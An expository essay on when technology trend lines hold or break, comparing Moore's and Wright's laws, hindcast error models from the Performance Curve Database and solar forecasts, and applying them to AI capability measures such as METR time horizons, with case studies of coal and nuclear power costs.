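# When AI trend lines hold and when they break

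## Trend lines and the points where they can break

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by extending a line fitted to past data. Engineers and economists have long used it to forecast quantities such as the cost of solar panels, the number of transistors on a chip and the fuel efficiency of airliners. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies that checked such forecasts against data withheld from the fit, on subjects from fighter jets to genetically modified cotton. In the last few years, trend extrapolation has also become a standard way to forecast artificial intelligence. Some trend lines stay straight for decades while others bend or stop, and forecasters would like to know which to expect.

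### Why the lines are straight

Most of these lines are straight only on a logarithmic scale, an axis on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same number (1, 10, 100, 1,000). Suppose a solar panel costs $100 and its price falls by 10 percent a year. Over the next three years it costs $90, $81 and $72.90. On an ordinary chart that curve flattens out, because 10 percent of a smaller price is a smaller drop. But the base-10 logarithms of the four prices are 2.000, 1.954, 1.908 and 1.863, each about 0.046 below the last. Equal steps make a straight line. The example is close to the real record: solar module prices fell by about 10 percent a year from 1980 to 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*

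The best-known line of this kind is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on leading chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959. In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that a technology's cost or performance changes by a constant percentage each year. For cost, Farmer and Lafond write it as

p(t) = p₀ · e^(μt)

where p₀ is the cost at the start, p(t) is the cost t years later and μ is the rate of change, negative when the cost falls. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log p(t) = log p₀ + μt, a straight line with slope μ. For the solar panel above, μ is about −0.105. Nothing in the formula fixes the rate, and rates differ enormously. Coal has fluctuated in price by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive. A watt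 of solar capacity became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013.

Theodore Wright had proposed a different law in 1936, from the manufacture of airplanes. Wright's law is the claim that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

cost = a · X^(−b)

Here X is the number of units ever made, and a and b are constants. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b = 0.32, the cost falls by about 20 percent with each doubling. The usual interpretation is learning by doing, in which a firm learns to make a product more cheaply as it makes more of it.

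Moore's law ties cost to time and Wright's law ties it to cumulative production, but the two are very hard to tell apart in past data. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate g, Wright's formula has cost falling at the constant rate b × g per year, which is Moore's law. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) examined 62 technologies and found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every one. The laws' predictions diverge only when that growth slows. Moore's law then has cost continuing to fall at the same rate, while Wright's law has the decline slowing because each doubling of cumulative production takes longer. A chart of past cost against time can't show which of these will happen.

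Nothing can grow by a constant percentage forever, and the usual picture of what happens instead is the S-curve: growth that starts out exponential, slows and levels off at a ceiling. The logistic curve is the usual formula:

Y(t) = L / (1 + a · e^(−bt))

L is the ceiling, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. The percentage growth rate at any moment is b × (1 − Y/L). At 1 percent of the ceiling, the quantity is still growing at 99 percent of its original rate, and at 10 percent of the ceiling, it is growing at 90 percent. A little noise in the data will hide a slowdown that small. This is one reason METR, an organization that tests AI models, declines to fit a logistic curve to its measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

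### How a line breaks

A regime boundary is a point where the process producing a trend changes, so that the old fit no longer describes new data. For example, the slope may change, with growth continuing at a new percentage rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the length of the tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace from 2024.

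A trend can also jump to a higher level, after which the old slope may resume. A jump worth many years of progress at the previous rate is called a discontinuity. Smaller steps are common enough that Sood and co-workers, one of the teams in Tsai and colleagues' review, built a forecasting model in which performance stays flat for a while and then steps up. On 25 technologies, including batteries, printers and computer memory, the model predicted the last five years of data better than smooth exponentials and S-curves did.

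Or growth stops. The airspeed record climbed for decades and then stuck at about 3,500 kilometers per hour.

The last case is easy to overlook because the measure fails, not the technology. In May 2026 METR warned in a notice on its chart of AI task lengths that readings above 16 hours are unreliable because the set of tasks behind the chart cannot support them. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Measures of older technologies have a similar problem. Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their database only if its unit had kept the same function throughout, but still warned that a transistor in a modern chip is rather different from the separate component of earlier decades.

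On a chart, a technology that has stopped improving and a measure that has stopped registering improvement can look identical. Both are flat lines.

When growth stops, it matters whether it hit a physical wall or a conceptual one. A physical wall is a limit set by a law of nature or a finite resource. An epidemic, for example, grows exponentially until it runs short of people to infect, so the size of the population fixes the ceiling in advance. A conceptual wall is a limit of the current method that only a different idea would lift. Propeller aircraft could go only so fast, but jet engines then raised the airspeed record further. The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the whole record as three or four generations of engine, each of which engineers improved to its limit and then replaced.

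Whether a forecaster sees a physical or a conceptual wall depends partly on how broadly they define the trend. The physics of air limits propellers as firmly as population limits an epidemic, so the wall was physical for propellers but conceptual for aircraft as a whole. Similarly, AI systems that learn from existing data have a finite supply, but researchers have kept finding new ways to generate more, and Astral Codex Ten treats how long they can continue as an open question. A trend can also stop without hitting a wall. According to the same essay, the airspeed record still stands partly because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop the next engine.

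### What the AI trends measure

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and forecasters discuss training runs on the order of 10²⁷ operations. Compute measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still counts it among the inputs with predictive value, because its growth follows from the economics of hardware.

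*Benchmark scores* usually give the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. No score can pass 100 percent, so every line of benchmark scores must flatten eventually, however fast the models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

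Epoch AI uses the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) to get around benchmark saturation. The index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using all the results together to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The points are arbitrary, like those of an IQ test. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. There is no maximum score, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

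A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR times professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The model itself is usually several times faster than the human. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon at two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025).

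### The dispute over simple extrapolation

Forecasters disagree about how much to trust trend lines. Some argue that simple extrapolation has predicted better than arguments for why progress must stop. Astral Codex Ten collects examples of trends that had to level off eventually but continued longer than forecasters expected. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would steady, but they kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected solar installation to level off, but it went on growing at the same pace. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released landed well above their curve.

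These failures are hand-picked, and the essay doesn't count the times somebody correctly predicted a leveling-off. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr, who works on METR's time horizons, gives a more personal version of the argument, in which people who follow AI start out suspicious of straight lines, make their own guesses about the future and then notice that the lines did better. joelbkr doesn't present this as strong proof, and counts only about 20 effective data points behind the METR trend. Older technologies provide firmer support. Farmer and Lafond found that their trends do break, but the breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to ruin forecasts.

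Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law to estimate how long a poorly understood trend will last. Under this rule of thumb, a process will go on for about as long as it already has. If the present era of AI began in 2019, the median guess in 2026 is that it will last seven more years. In the simplest form of the rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting another s years. For an era that is seven years old, that gives a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years and a 22 percent chance of a break before then. According to the essay, the rule is meant for forecasters who don't understand the process generating a trend, and those who do can make better predictions.

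A trend line drawn without a model of its causes gives little indication of when the trend will end. For example, joelbkr describes a model, developed with Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin, in which progress in AI methods depends on growth in computing power. If that growth slows, AI could reach its milestones substantially later. A trend line fitted to past time horizons would miss this delay because it doesn't account for compute. The causal model can also be wrong, since some progress in methods may need little compute, and AI systems may themselves supply enough research labor to make up for the slower growth in computing power.

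If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* raises a second objection. It grants that a steady trend line will often continue for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows what the AI will be able to do at that point. Perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, has followed a straight line, yet no one could have used that line to predict how well a given model would play chess.

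Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI has a proper unit, one that represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is not 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who scores four. Lewis thinks the ECI and the time horizon show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, although on ordinary axes the ECI rises in a gentle straight line and the time horizon shoots upward. This fits Epoch AI's rule of thumb that, when the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though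 both are tenfold increases.

On an exponential trend, an error in the height of the line often affects a forecast less than one would think. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time stayed within 10 percent of its original value in every variation. If horizons double every seven months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a predicted date by a little over eight months.

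In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80 percent success and compared them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. The converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap must come from the tasks, since METR's are self-contained and clearly specified and office work seldom is. A constant 33-fold gap would still leave the trend usable, because it amounts to five doublings, or a delay of about three years if horizons double every seven months. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that persists, the benchmark and workplace trends have different slopes, and a fixed delay can't convert one into the other.

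## How often straight lines have held in technology cost records

The best evidence on how long trend lines last comes from cost records for older technologies. Béla Nagy and his collaborators gathered many of these records into the Performance Curve Database at the Santa Fe Institute. Each series gives the cost or price of one unit of a product, year by year, and usually how much the industry made. The units differ by product. In the copy on Baselight, a data platform, urea is priced in 1966 dollars per pound and Danish wind turbines in kroner per kilowatt.

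The researchers who collected these cost records took what they could find in research articles, government reports and market research, rather than sampling technologies at random. For their 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues kept a series if it covered both cost and production for at least ten years without a gap, which left 62 series of 10 to 39 years each. Farmer and Lafond, who needed only costs, removed near-duplicates, added a few other sources and ended up with 66 series, from 8 years for the sweetener sorbitol to 79 years for American milk. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) plots them all on one chart covering 1929 to 2013.

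### Six laws and a near tie

Nagy and colleagues used the database to compare six formulas for how cost falls, including Moore's law and Wright's law. A third, by Goddard, ties cost to the industry's output in the current year, so all progress comes from economies of scale and none from experience. The other three modify or combine these formulas.

| Law | What cost depends on | Performance in the hindcasts |
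|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best, by a small margin |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

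Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They picked a year in a series, fitted each formula to the data before it, predicted the cost in a later year and compared the prediction with the record. They did this for every usable pair of years. Nordhaus's formula, which uses both time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the statistical comparison. The two usually rise together, so a fit can't reliably separate their effects on cost.

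The other five laws produced 37,745 errors. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs. The square root of the error's size started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew in a straight line, by 0.024 to 0.028 for each year ahead. With typical values of 0.17 and 0.025 and base-10 logarithms, a forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. A solar panel whose price falls by 10 percent a year costs just over a third as much after ten years, so a forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 is still closer than assuming the price won't change.

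Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting laws. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast, and the costs of all four changed slowly.

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Moore's law and Wright's law imply the same decline in cost when production grows exponentially. Nagy and colleagues checked this by separately measuring the decline in cost, Wright's exponent and the growth rate of cumulative production in each series. The decline was close to the exponent times the growth rate. Solar panels fit this relation almost perfectly in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). Their exponent is 0.380 and their cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year, which implies a decline of 0.1209 a year, compared with a measured decline of 0.1213.

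Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts on 51 technologies to compare Wright's law with Moore's law. They supplied Wright's law with actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know, while Moore's law had only past costs. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When one law forecast too low, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

The reason is that cumulative production is very smooth. A bad year for a factory is a large change in that year's output but a small change in everything the industry has ever made. In the series for primary aluminum, the growth of annual output had a standard deviation of 0.26, against 0.04 for cumulative output. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate rule for this. If production grows at an average rate g and its growth has variance σ², the growth of cumulative production has variance

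σ² × tanh(g/2)

When g is 10 percent a year, the hyperbolic tangent is about 0.05, so about 95 percent of the variance disappears. Knowing cumulative production therefore adds hardly anything to knowing the date. Wright's law would do better if production were erratic, because large swings would make its exponent easier to estimate.

Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies with non-exponential production to tell the laws apart, so the tie doesn't show that both are equally true. The difference matters to a government considering a subsidy. If experience causes costs to fall, paying firms to produce more will make them fall sooner, while under Moore's law it will have no effect on costs. But a correlation between cost and production could also arise because cheaper products sell better.

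Outside this database, *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016) compared the two kinds of law on technical performance in 28 fields. Performance followed an exponential in time in all 28. Fewer than half fit a power law like Wright's equally well when effort was measured by patents. It concludes that Moore's law better describes long-run progress across many designs, and that experience curves may suit a single design in a single factory. By that reasoning, Moore's law is the closer comparison for AI, because each model on a chart is a new design.

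### How large an error to expect

A forecast is more useful with a probability attached. Farmer and Lafond worked out how much error to expect from an extrapolation, then checked their answer against the database.

The usual way to extrapolate is to fit a straight line through the logarithms of past costs. This treats each year's distance from the line as temporary, so an expensive year has no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond treated it as permanent. Their model is a random walk with drift:

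y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. If a shortage of materials makes a product 20 percent more expensive this year, the model applies later changes to that higher cost, which has no tendency to return to the old line.

The forecast extends the latest cost τ years ahead at the average rate of the last m yearly changes. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because the costs in between cancel out.

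Two things make the forecast wrong. New shocks arrive after the forecast date, and over τ years they add K²τ to the expected squared error. The slope is also uncertain, because it is an average of m noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m, and a wrong slope carries the forecast further from the truth each year, which adds K²τ²/m. The total is K²(τ + τ²/m). Since the forecaster has to estimate K from the same m changes, Farmer and Lafond include a factor for small samples. In units of the estimated K², the expected squared error is

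(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.15, roughly the value for solar panels, and the forecast is for ten years ahead. With 33 past changes, and without the small-sample factor, the sum is 10 + 100/33, or about 13. Its square root is 3.6, and multiplying by 0.15 gives 0.54. This is the error in the natural logarithm of cost, so the typical error in cost is a factor of e^0.54, or about 1.7. With only 5 past changes, the sum is 10 + 100/5 = 30 and the typical error is a factor of about 2.3. Including the small-sample factor hardly changes the first error but raises the second to about 3.2.

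The error from a wrong slope equals the error from future shocks when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the record, m. At longer horizons, the error from the slope is larger.

The formula so far assumes that each shock is independent of the one before. In the records, years of unusually fast decline tended to follow one another, which moved costs further from the forecast. Squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. In the worked example, again without the small-sample factor, this correction raises the typical error from 1.7 to about 2.1 with 33 past changes, and from 2.3 to about 2.9 with 5.

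Part of that match is built in, since they chose θ to fit the errors. Estimates of θ from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, and with that value the model's predicted distribution of errors failed their statistical test. But a single value, 0.63, worked for all forecast lengths from 1 to 20 years without being adjusted for each one.

The test covered 53 technologies that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five past changes, so that even short series could supply many forecasts. They forecast up to 20 years ahead from every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts. To see whether chance could explain the remaining mismatches, they ran the same forecasts on artificial cost histories generated from the model. The errors grew with time about as fast as the formula predicts. The results also held when they discarded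 half the technologies at random.

### Faster technologies are noisier

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger shocks. A straight-line fit gives

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

with an R² of 0.87, meaning that the improvement rate accounts for 87 percent of the variation in noise between technologies. Milk improved by about 2 percent a year with noise of about 2 percent. Computer memory improved at a logarithmic rate of 0.45 a year with noise of 0.38. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investors may be trading risk for return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

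AI trends are faster than nearly all the trends in the database. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed for a given level of language model performance fell by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year. Treated as a cost trend, this gives a μ of about −0.97, for which the fit implies a K of about 0.76. With five past changes, a forecast three years ahead would typically be off by a factor of about five, even before the small-sample and autocorrelation corrections.

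Efficiency would grow about 19-fold in the same three years, so an error of a factor of five is equivalent to about 1.7 years of progress. For solar panels, the same calculation gives an error of only 1.4 times in price, but that is more than three years of progress at 10 percent a year. A fast trend can therefore be much worse than a slow one at predicting a level but better at predicting a date. This makes the noise less of a problem for forecasting when AI will reach a given level.

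The estimate of K for AI is rough. Only five of the 53 technologies (transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) improved faster than about 12 percent a year, so these five largely determine the fit for fast-improving technologies. Only DNA sequencing came close to the AI rate. A second fit by Farmer and Lafond, on logarithmic scales, would put K for AI nearer 0.5 and the typical error after three years at a factor of three.

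### Solar forecasts against the outcome

The solar panel record is the longest-running test of these methods on data the forecasters had not yet seen. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources into a series from 1975 to 2024. The last, from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), covers panels sold in Europe from 2010. According to *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* (2026), a panel in 2024 cost 0.2 percent of its 1975 price, an average decline of 12 percent a year.

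Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of residential solar electricity. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). These ranges show the typical size of an error and are not confidence limits.

This forecast was right that solar costs would fall, but across the wider market they fell faster than it implied. PV Tech's *IRENA*, a news article on the agency's figures, reports that solar electricity cost 90 percent less in 2023 than in 2010. That is a decline of about 16 percent a year, while going from 6 cents to 2 cents over a decade requires only about 10 percent. It is still uncertain whether residential solar electricity reached 6 cents in 2020. Nagy and colleagues put the cost at industrial scale at about two-thirds of the residential cost, and panel prices leave out installation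 and other equipment. Even a residential cost within the forecast's range would be weak confirmation, because the range allows for half or double the central figure.

Farmer and Lafond's solar panel forecast can be checked more cleanly. Starting from 2013, when panels cost $0.82 per watt, they expected the price to keep falling by about 10 percent a year and gave a 5 percent chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast for 2019 was about $0.45. The recorded price, in Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, was $0.38 in 2019 dollars, which is a little less in 2013 dollars. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, less than the typical factor of about 1.5 that their formula (without corrections) gives for a six-year forecast.

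Extending the trend line for production has worked less well. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy use had grown by 42.5 percent a year for three decades and would reach 20 percent of the world's energy in 2027 if that continued. They gave no error estimates and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* puts solar at 3.2 percent of the world's electricity in 2020 and 8.7 percent in 2025. Electricity is about 40 percent of energy use, so the 2025 figure is roughly 3.5 percent of all energy. Reaching 20 percent by 2027 would take nearly sixfold growth in two years. The forecasts that Farmer and Lafond were criticizing look likely to be too low. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar at 16 percent of electricity in 2050, a level it would pass around 2028 at its recent rate of growth.

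Wright's law predicts that prices fall more slowly when production grows more slowly, but Moore's law does not. Panel prices fell by about 8.5 percent a year from 2020 to 2024, below the long-run average of 12 percent. The slowdown is in the direction Wright's law predicts, but the shortfall is only about half of what ordinary noise would typically produce in four years.

### Which technologies the records leave out

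Farmer and Lafond began with 66 series and dropped 13, including crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The test used each complete series, including the later years that the hindcasts were meant to predict, so a forecaster working partway through the record could not have known which technologies to leave out. A technology whose costs fell for a decade and then rose could have failed the test, which would have kept its bad forecasts out of the count.

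Excluding a technology doesn't always make the method look better. Refined cane sugar is among the 13 exclusions, yet Nagy and colleagues found it one of the easiest products to forecast, because its trend was nearly flat. Brazilian ethanol became about 5 percent cheaper a year on average, but its price was so volatile that 25 years of data weren't enough to establish the decline. The 53 results therefore show only how well someone could have forecast, partway through the record, technologies now known to have improved over the whole of it.

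A bigger problem is that the database probably overrepresents technologies that succeeded. A product that failed after three years leaves no ten-year record, and researchers have little reason to publish an experience curve for something that never got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data probably have a strong sample bias for this reason. Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare, and reply that beer and offshore gas pipelines show it too, at slower rates. But because the data come largely from published examples, they can't establish how rare exponential improvement is.

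Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, used patents to estimate yearly improvement rates for nearly all definable technologies. Their coverage therefore doesn't depend on which technologies' costs someone happened to record. But the estimated rates can't show whether a trend line stayed straight, because they aren't records of improvement over time.

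The 53 technologies are also less varied than they might seem. Roughly three-quarters are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Those series end just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of the raw materials for plastics and many other chemicals, so hindcasts based on them can't show whether the shock broke any of the trends.

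Longer series also count for more, because they contain more pairs of years. Milk accounts for about 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or one in five. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight made no important difference. But equal weighting can't make up for the lack of long-range evidence, because only nine series are long enough to test even one forecast 20 years ahead.

The product being priced can also change over time. A television set from the end of a data series is much better than one from the start, so the fall in price understates the progress. Coal and nuclear power have been made cleaner and safer, which improved them but raised their cost. Farmer and Lafond argue that such problems add noise and that forecasts would be more accurate with consistent units. That is plausible, but they could not test it, because correcting the units would have taken too much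 work and dropping every doubtful series would have left little data.

The main limitation of these records for AI is that they track cost, while the AI trends that attract the most attention are about ability. Records of technical performance are somewhat closer to ability. They include the 28 exponential trends in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* and the rates in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), which reports that technologies improve by 3.1 to 65 percent a year and that each one's rate stays roughly constant. Because these are still engineering measures, they make steady progress in AI hardware and efficiency a reasonable starting assumption, but give much weaker grounds for assuming that benchmark scores or time horizons will follow a straight line.

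### Forecasting through the breaks

Several of the 53 series contain clear breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond left these breaks in the data and did not model them. They counted the hindcast errors that breaks caused along with all the others. The match between predicted and actual errors therefore accounts for breaks as frequent and as large as those in these technologies.

Farmer and Lafond's formula can give roughly the right spread of outcomes across many technologies without identifying the ones about to change course, just as a life insurer can estimate how many customers will die in a year without knowing which ones. This limitation matters to someone with a stake in one technology, because a sudden change of slope may be well within the error range for technologies in general and still ruin a plan that depended on the central forecast.

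The hindcasts also give some evidence that breaks are not common. Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank as they lengthened the window from 4 past changes to 16, about as much as one would expect if each technology had a constant slope. If slopes changed often, old data would mislead, and a forecaster would do best to use only the last few years. They also found no strong sign that shifting trends made errors grow faster with time than a random walk allows, though they had thought this quite plausible.

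In their correction for autocorrelation, Farmer and Lafond needed a θ of 0.63 to explain the errors, although the individual series averaged about 0.25. Breaks may account for some of the difference, because occasional changes of slope would enlarge the errors in much the same way as autocorrelation. If so, the correction works only as long as breaks remain about as common as they were in the database. If a technology depends on one scarce input, or on spending that can't keep growing, its cost trend could break more often than those of milk or polystyrene did.

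Farmer and Lafond found no clear tendency for forecasts up to 11 years ahead to be too high or too low. Beyond that, progress tended to be a little slower than the line predicted. The evidence is thin because so few series are that long, but it is consistent with some of these technologies beginning to level off.

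## Parts that stop improving and physical limits

A cost trend can level off even while engineers keep improving a technology as fast as before. Most products have several parts, which don't all get cheaper at the same rate. As the improving parts get cheaper, the others make up more of the total cost, until they are nearly all of it.

Suppose a product costs $100 to make. Of that, $90 falls by 20 percent a year and $10 never changes. A forecaster draws a straight line on a logarithmic scale through the total costs in years 0 and 5, which gives a decline of 17 percent a year.

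| Year | Improving part | Fixed part | True total | Straight-line forecast | Fall in total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90.00 | $10 | $100.00 | $100.00 | 18% |
| 5 | $29.49 | $10 | $39.49 | $39.49 | 15% |
| 10 | $9.66 | $10 | $19.66 | $15.59 | 10% |
| 20 | $1.04 | $10 | $11.04 | $2.43 | 2% |

By year 20 the true cost is more than four times the forecast. Each year the total falls by 20 percent times the improving part's share of the cost, and that share shrinks, so the decline slows from the first year. The early slowdown, from 18 percent to 15, is hard to see in real data because Farmer and Lafond's fit implies random shocks of about 16 percent a year for a technology improving this fast. But someone with a breakdown of the cost could have predicted the $10 floor at the start.

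The same thing can happen under Wright's law. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, give the formula

C(x) = C₀ × [(1 − α) + α(x/x₀)^(−b)]

where C₀ is the cost when cumulative production is x₀, and α is the share of that cost that falls with experience (0.9 in the example above). However large production becomes, the cost never drops below (1 − α)C₀.

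A part can also hold back the total by improving slowly. Ouassou and colleagues describe an analysis of electrolyzers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The bipolar plates started at 51 percent of the cost of a cell and were among the fastest components to get cheaper. After a thousandfold increase in production, their share would fall to 24 percent, and the cell would get cheaper more slowly because most of the remaining cost would be in components with less room to improve.

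The result also depends on what the forecaster counts as part of the product. According to a study in the same review, the investment cost of electrolyzers fell by about 18 percent with each doubling of capacity, but the cost of producing hydrogen hardly changed, because most of that cost was energy. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, point out that the cells account for less than half the capital cost of an electrolysis project. The rest goes to supporting equipment, engineering and construction, where costs may fall more slowly and depend on local experience.

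### Coal power and the price of coal

Coal-fired electricity is a well-documented case of a technology with one part that didn't improve. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed its cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006. They added up three components for each kilowatt-hour:

cost = operation and maintenance + (coal price + transport) / (energy density × efficiency) + (construction cost × repayment factor) / hours of full output per year

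The second term is the cost of fuel and the third is the cost of capital. The repayment factor spreads the construction cost, with interest, over 30 years.

| Component | Usual share of cost | Up to 1970 | 1970 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 50–65% | Fell, mainly because plants became more efficient | Jumped 70% by 1974, but ended slightly below its 1970 level |
| Operation and maintenance | 5–15% | Fell | Rose slightly |
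| Capital | 25–40% | Fell as construction became cheaper and plants ran for more of the year | Rose steeply as construction costs doubled by 1987, then stayed high |

Between 1902 and 1970, the total cost of coal-fired electricity fell by 90 percent, to about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2006 money. Higher efficiency (the share of the coal's energy that becomes electricity) accounted for 55 percent of the fall, and running plants closer to full capacity accounted for another 26 percent. Neither efficiency nor capacity use can exceed 100 percent, so about four-fifths of the decline came from sources that were certain to run out.

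Efficiency stopped improving first. The earliest plants converted less than 3 percent of the coal's energy into electricity. By about 1960 the average had reached 32 to 34 percent, where it stayed for the next half century. The total cost didn't start rising until about 1970, so anyone tracking the components could have seen the largest source of improvement stop roughly a decade before the trend reversed.

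The price of coal itself never trended downward. McNerney and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that it followed a random walk, and they found no statistically significant drift. They argue that this is because people can store and trade coal. If its price were predictably going to rise, speculators would buy it now and push the price up at once. Nobody can profit in the same way from a predictable improvement in boiler design.

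They concluded that coal prices set a "fluctuating floor" under the cost of electricity. If construction costs started falling again, electricity would get cheaper for a while, but fuel would become a larger share of its cost and the price of coal would eventually determine it. In the two decades to 2006, fuel and capital contributed about equally, so even if power plants had cost nothing to build, the cost of electricity would have fallen only by roughly half. Higher efficiency would not help much either, because raising it from 33 to 43 percent would lower fuel costs by only 23 percent, whereas past efficiency gains had lowered them more than tenfold.

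But the floor did not cause the reversal in 1970. Coal prices jumped after the oil embargo of 1973, and construction became more expensive, partly because new laws required pollution controls. Higher construction costs account for 88 percent of the net increase from 1970 to 2006, and economists only partly understand why they rose. The prediction that the floor would limit a future decline is well supported but has not yet been tested.

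Pollution controls also changed what a power plant had to do. McNerney and colleagues compare this change to the end of Ford's Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law closely until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive cars. They suggest an extrapolation may hold only while the requirements for the product stay the same.

### Nuclear power

Construction, the largest part of the cost of nuclear power, became more expensive as the United States built more plants. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Official guidelines and energy models had assumed that costs would fall by 1 to 10 percent per doubling.

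An average over all plants could hide progress on individual designs, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked at the four most widely built designs separately. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

They then split the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. A 1988 government account attributes the increase to new regulations introduced during construction, repeated design changes in response, and the resulting rework. The reactor was nominally the same product throughout, and a forecast based on its hardware would have missed most of the increase.

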